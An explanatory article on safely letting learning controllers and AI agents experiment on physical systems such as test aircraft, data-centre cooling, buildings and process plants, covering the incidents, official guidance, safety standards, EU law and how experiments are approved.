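The powered test aircraft, the E1, had a good backup in its remote pilot, who handled takeoff and landing and could return to direct control with a switch. One of the controllers flew only once, and the pilot needed the switch on that flight. The software had frozen its model, including some values that depend on airspeed, at half the target speed. The automatic throttle then accelerated the aircraft. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so each movement of a control surface became about four times as powerful, but the gains stayed high. The aircraft began an unstable roll oscillation,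 and the pilot took over.

Freezing a model when data are poor can prevent bursting, but this flight shows that the software must freeze only quantities that stay constant. Snyder and colleagues concluded that the software should recalculate speed-dependent values from current measurements.

The team also deliberately made the E1 unstable by feeding measurements back to some of its control surfaces. In the hardest of these tests, the learning controller steadied the aircraft after a couple of pitch oscillations, whereas the pilot could barely control it. The pilot alone would have been a poor backup, but the team could make the aircraft stable again by switching off the extra feedback, which would not be possible if real damage had caused the instability.

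The project's unusual Woodstock glider went out of control on both of its flights. The team released it from a tethered balloon, so it started slowly and at an extreme angle to the airflow. Data from those conditions were unlikely to yield a good model. On the first flight, the controller immediately raised the tail into the balloon's support structure. This disabled the tail, and the glider spiralled upside down to the ground.

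On the second flight, the glider cleared the balloon but stalled in an early turn, which it had to make because the test range was small. A faulty altimeter then triggered its landing mode, which held the nose up and prolonged the stall. Snyder and colleagues describe no pilot takeover on either flight. Unlike the E1, the glider had to learn before any controller had been shown to keep it flying.

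The documents identify who could stop an E1 test but not who authorised the flights. Researchers have continued to develop controllers that change while in use. According to Defense Advancement's *Aurora Flight Sciences Demonstrates AI-Enabled FALCON Control Technology*, Aurora demonstrated a system in late 2025 that lets land, sea and air vehicles modify their control laws as conditions change. The system can assist a human operator or control the vehicle itself.

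### Exploring the controls of cooling systems

In 2018, Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, reported an experiment on a large Google data centre in use. Their software started with a model that predicted no change at all. It learned by varying the fan speed and water valve of each of many dozens of cooling units. Every 30 seconds, it changed each control $u$ by a random amount $v$:

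$$u_{t+1}=\max\bigl(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u_t+v_t)\bigr),\qquad -\Delta\le v_t\le\Delta.$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from past operation. The step limit $\Delta$ protected the hardware from wear. After three hours, the software stopped exploring and used its model to control the server floor.

Lazic and colleagues then compared this model with two others, running a controller based on each for about a day. Their cost measure combined fan power and water use, and they compared periods when temperature and pressure were close to target:

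| Data behind the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 |
| One week of normal operation | 117.9 |
| Three hours under a controller that did not explore | 140.4 |

The model trained on exploration data also had the lowest cost in each of four combinations of water temperature and server load, so its advantage is less likely to be due to favorable conditions on the day of the test. This is rare evidence from real equipment that a short, bounded experiment can be more useful for training a controller than 56 times as much routine data.

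The limits applied to each control separately. The fans and valves had previously run in only a narrow set of combinations, so a range that was safe for one unit might not be safe when every unit was at the edge of its range at once. Independent random movements are unlikely to produce that combination, but an agent that chose its own probes could produce it deliberately. The paper does not specify who approved the exploration, what would have stopped it or how the old controllers would have resumed.

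*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later Google system. Operators had first carried out the AI's recommendations by hand, but they found this too much work, so Google let the AI send commands directly every five minutes. The cloud software discarded actions with uncertain effects and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's local control system then checked them again.

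If the safety limits were violated, Google's system automatically moved to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a sudden change. Operators could return to the site's ordinary rules at any time. Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some energy savings. Discarding every uncertain action also rules out informative experiments.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to allow some exploration in two commercial buildings. Their agent chose temperature and flow setpoints and switched equipment on and off. Several neural networks predicted the effects of each possible action, and the agent kept an action only if

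$$\mu_c+\alpha\sigma_c\le c_{\max}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average prediction for a quantity such as a water temperature, $\sigma_c$ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $c_{\max}$ is the limit. Among the remaining actions, the agent usually avoided those whose energy use was uncertain, but on a set fraction of decisions it favoured them in order to learn. In both cases, a larger $\sigma_c$ made an action less likely to pass the safety check.

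The agent had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later measurements. It could guarantee only that it would stay within the action limits, because meeting the measurement limits depended on its predictions. The building managers tolerated small violations of the measurement limits. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it, but nobody approved individual actions. The managers and Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, helped to set the limits, and the software retrained the agent every day within them.

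The agent and the old controller alternated days for about three months at each site. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The alternation was meant to make the comparison fair, but it also tested the return to normal control every other day. This regular testing is useful because a fallback that staff use only in emergencies may stop working without anyone noticing.

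More recent evidence from live cooling systems is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on the same two buildings and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad rollout. It excludes Google's data centres for lack of a public primary source showing that reinforcement learning was used to control them and not only to make predictions. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there.

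### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most directly relevant official advice. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, independent sensor readings or other triggers that bring in a person. An agent could therefore act within approved limits and call an operator when it reaches a limit. The agencies are stricter about protective decisions, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be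 used to make safety decisions".

Testing should begin on dedicated test equipment and move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulation, before operators test the AI in production. This order can expose an experimenting agent's software faults and bad commands early, but unknown behaviour that exists only in the real plant still has to be tested there.

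The agencies also want operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. They want staff to practise manual operation, record the AI's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, and add AI failures to their emergency procedures. The guidance favours sending data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network. An agent that orders probes needs some access, so engineers have to restrict it, for example with a connection that accepts only whitelisted operations.

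### Keeping protection separate from control

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for automatic protective systems in the process industries. It requires engineers to keep these systems independent enough of ordinary control that a control failure cannot compromise them. The tank's separate 90 °C thermostat follows this principle if it has its own sensor and its own way to cut the power. An AI agent that adjusts setpoints is then part of ordinary control, and its software does not have to meet the thermostat's reliability requirement.

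Even if the protective system is separate, it is not acceptable for probes to rely on it. The standard's usual reliability grades for such systems assume that the plant needs them no more than once a year. Suppose the thermostat develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average, and staff test it every year. A fault goes undetected for about six months on average, so the thermostat is out of action about 1% of the time.

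If normal operation overheats the tank once every ten years, overheating without protection will happen about once in 1,000 years. If the agent's probes overheat the tank every month, a probe will probably run into each hidden fault before the annual test finds it, so overheating without protection will happen about once in 50 years, 20 times as often. Engineers should therefore treat any trip caused by a probe as a failure of the experiment's limits, even if the thermostat works.

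Standards bodies are still working out when AI can perform a protective function itself. In 2024, ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, that classifies AI systems by their role in a safety function and by how well existing safety methods can cover the technology. They also began work on a more detailed specification, TS 22440. CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that international AI standards were still aimed mainly at ordinary computing, and that AI systems might not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

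### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the Act, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property.

For critical infrastructure, an explanatory passage narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An agent that runs the plant might therefore fall outside the high-risk category even though its probes could cause harm, while an AI safety filter might fall inside it. Operators need legal advice on the particular system, and calling the agent an "optimiser" does not settle whether it is high-risk.

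The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a way to intervene or stop them safely. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. For the tank, a provider might document that the agent may set the controller's response between 0.3 and 0.9 kW per degree. Retuning within that range would be a planned change, but a new controller that the agent wrote for itself would probably not be.

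The EU Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if doing so could create a hazard. Someone who later substantially modifies the machine can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

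An amendment to the EU's AI Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

| Text | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | Voluntary | Published 3 December 2025 |
| IEC 61511 | Binding only where a law, regulator or contract requires it | Second edition published in 2016 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advisory | Published in 2024 |
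| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

None of these texts sets a numerical limit on probing. A general limit would make little sense, since 20 MW is a small change on the Pacific DC Intertie but could black out a small island's grid. Instead, the people who know the plant set the limits, as in Bonneville's test plan. A company can therefore follow every general rule and still choose a dangerous probe.

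### Approve each experiment, or approve the limits?

Bonneville's staff approve each day of testing, while the building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues approved a set of limits within which the agent could act freely. Approving limits takes much less work than reviewing every decision. An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, or about 13,000 over 45 days, and a person spending one minute on each would need more than 200 hours to review them. Google's operators stopped implementing the AI's recommendations by hand for a similar reason.

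Frequent approval can also weaken the check. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer sees about three and a half days of harmless proposals for each dangerous one, and may start approving proposals by habit. Bonneville avoids this problem because it tests only a few days a year, and its staff can postpone a test when operators are busy.

Setting an envelope takes more thought in advance. Luo and colleagues found that building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list every one beforehand. Some combinations of their limits left the agent with no permitted action. Engineers can build up the list by reviewing each proposal for the first few weeks and turning every rejection into a written limit. Google similarly started with recommendations before moving to direct control, which gave operators time to learn how the system behaved.

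Some approvals should remain even for familiar tests. Bonneville's engineers have used 20 MW signals for decades, yet they still need a permit on the day of a test because grid conditions change. Software can check measurable conditions such as damping, but the dispatcher may also know about a storm, a repair crew or a shortage of staff. One permit can cover a session of many small probes, as long as the software cancels it when conditions change.

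Neither kind of approval replaces an automatic stop. The E1's pilot was watching the aircraft when it began to oscillate and could take over with a switch. A plant operator who supervises several systems may need minutes to notice and understand a problem. That could be fast enough for the heated tank, which changes slowly, but not for an aircraft or a power grid. If the plant can leave its safe set before a person could reasonably respond, the backup controller has to act first and alert the operator afterwards.

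Individual approval makes most sense for a probe that is untried, permanently uses up a margin, or starts from an unfamiliar condition. The approver should see the largest predicted effect, the stopping rule and the plan for returning to normal operation, and should have the authority to refuse. For small probes whose effects engineers have already measured, a pre-approved envelope lets operators keep their attention on the plant. Like the tank's widened power limit, the envelope should lapse after maintenance, a change of sensors or an unexpected response.
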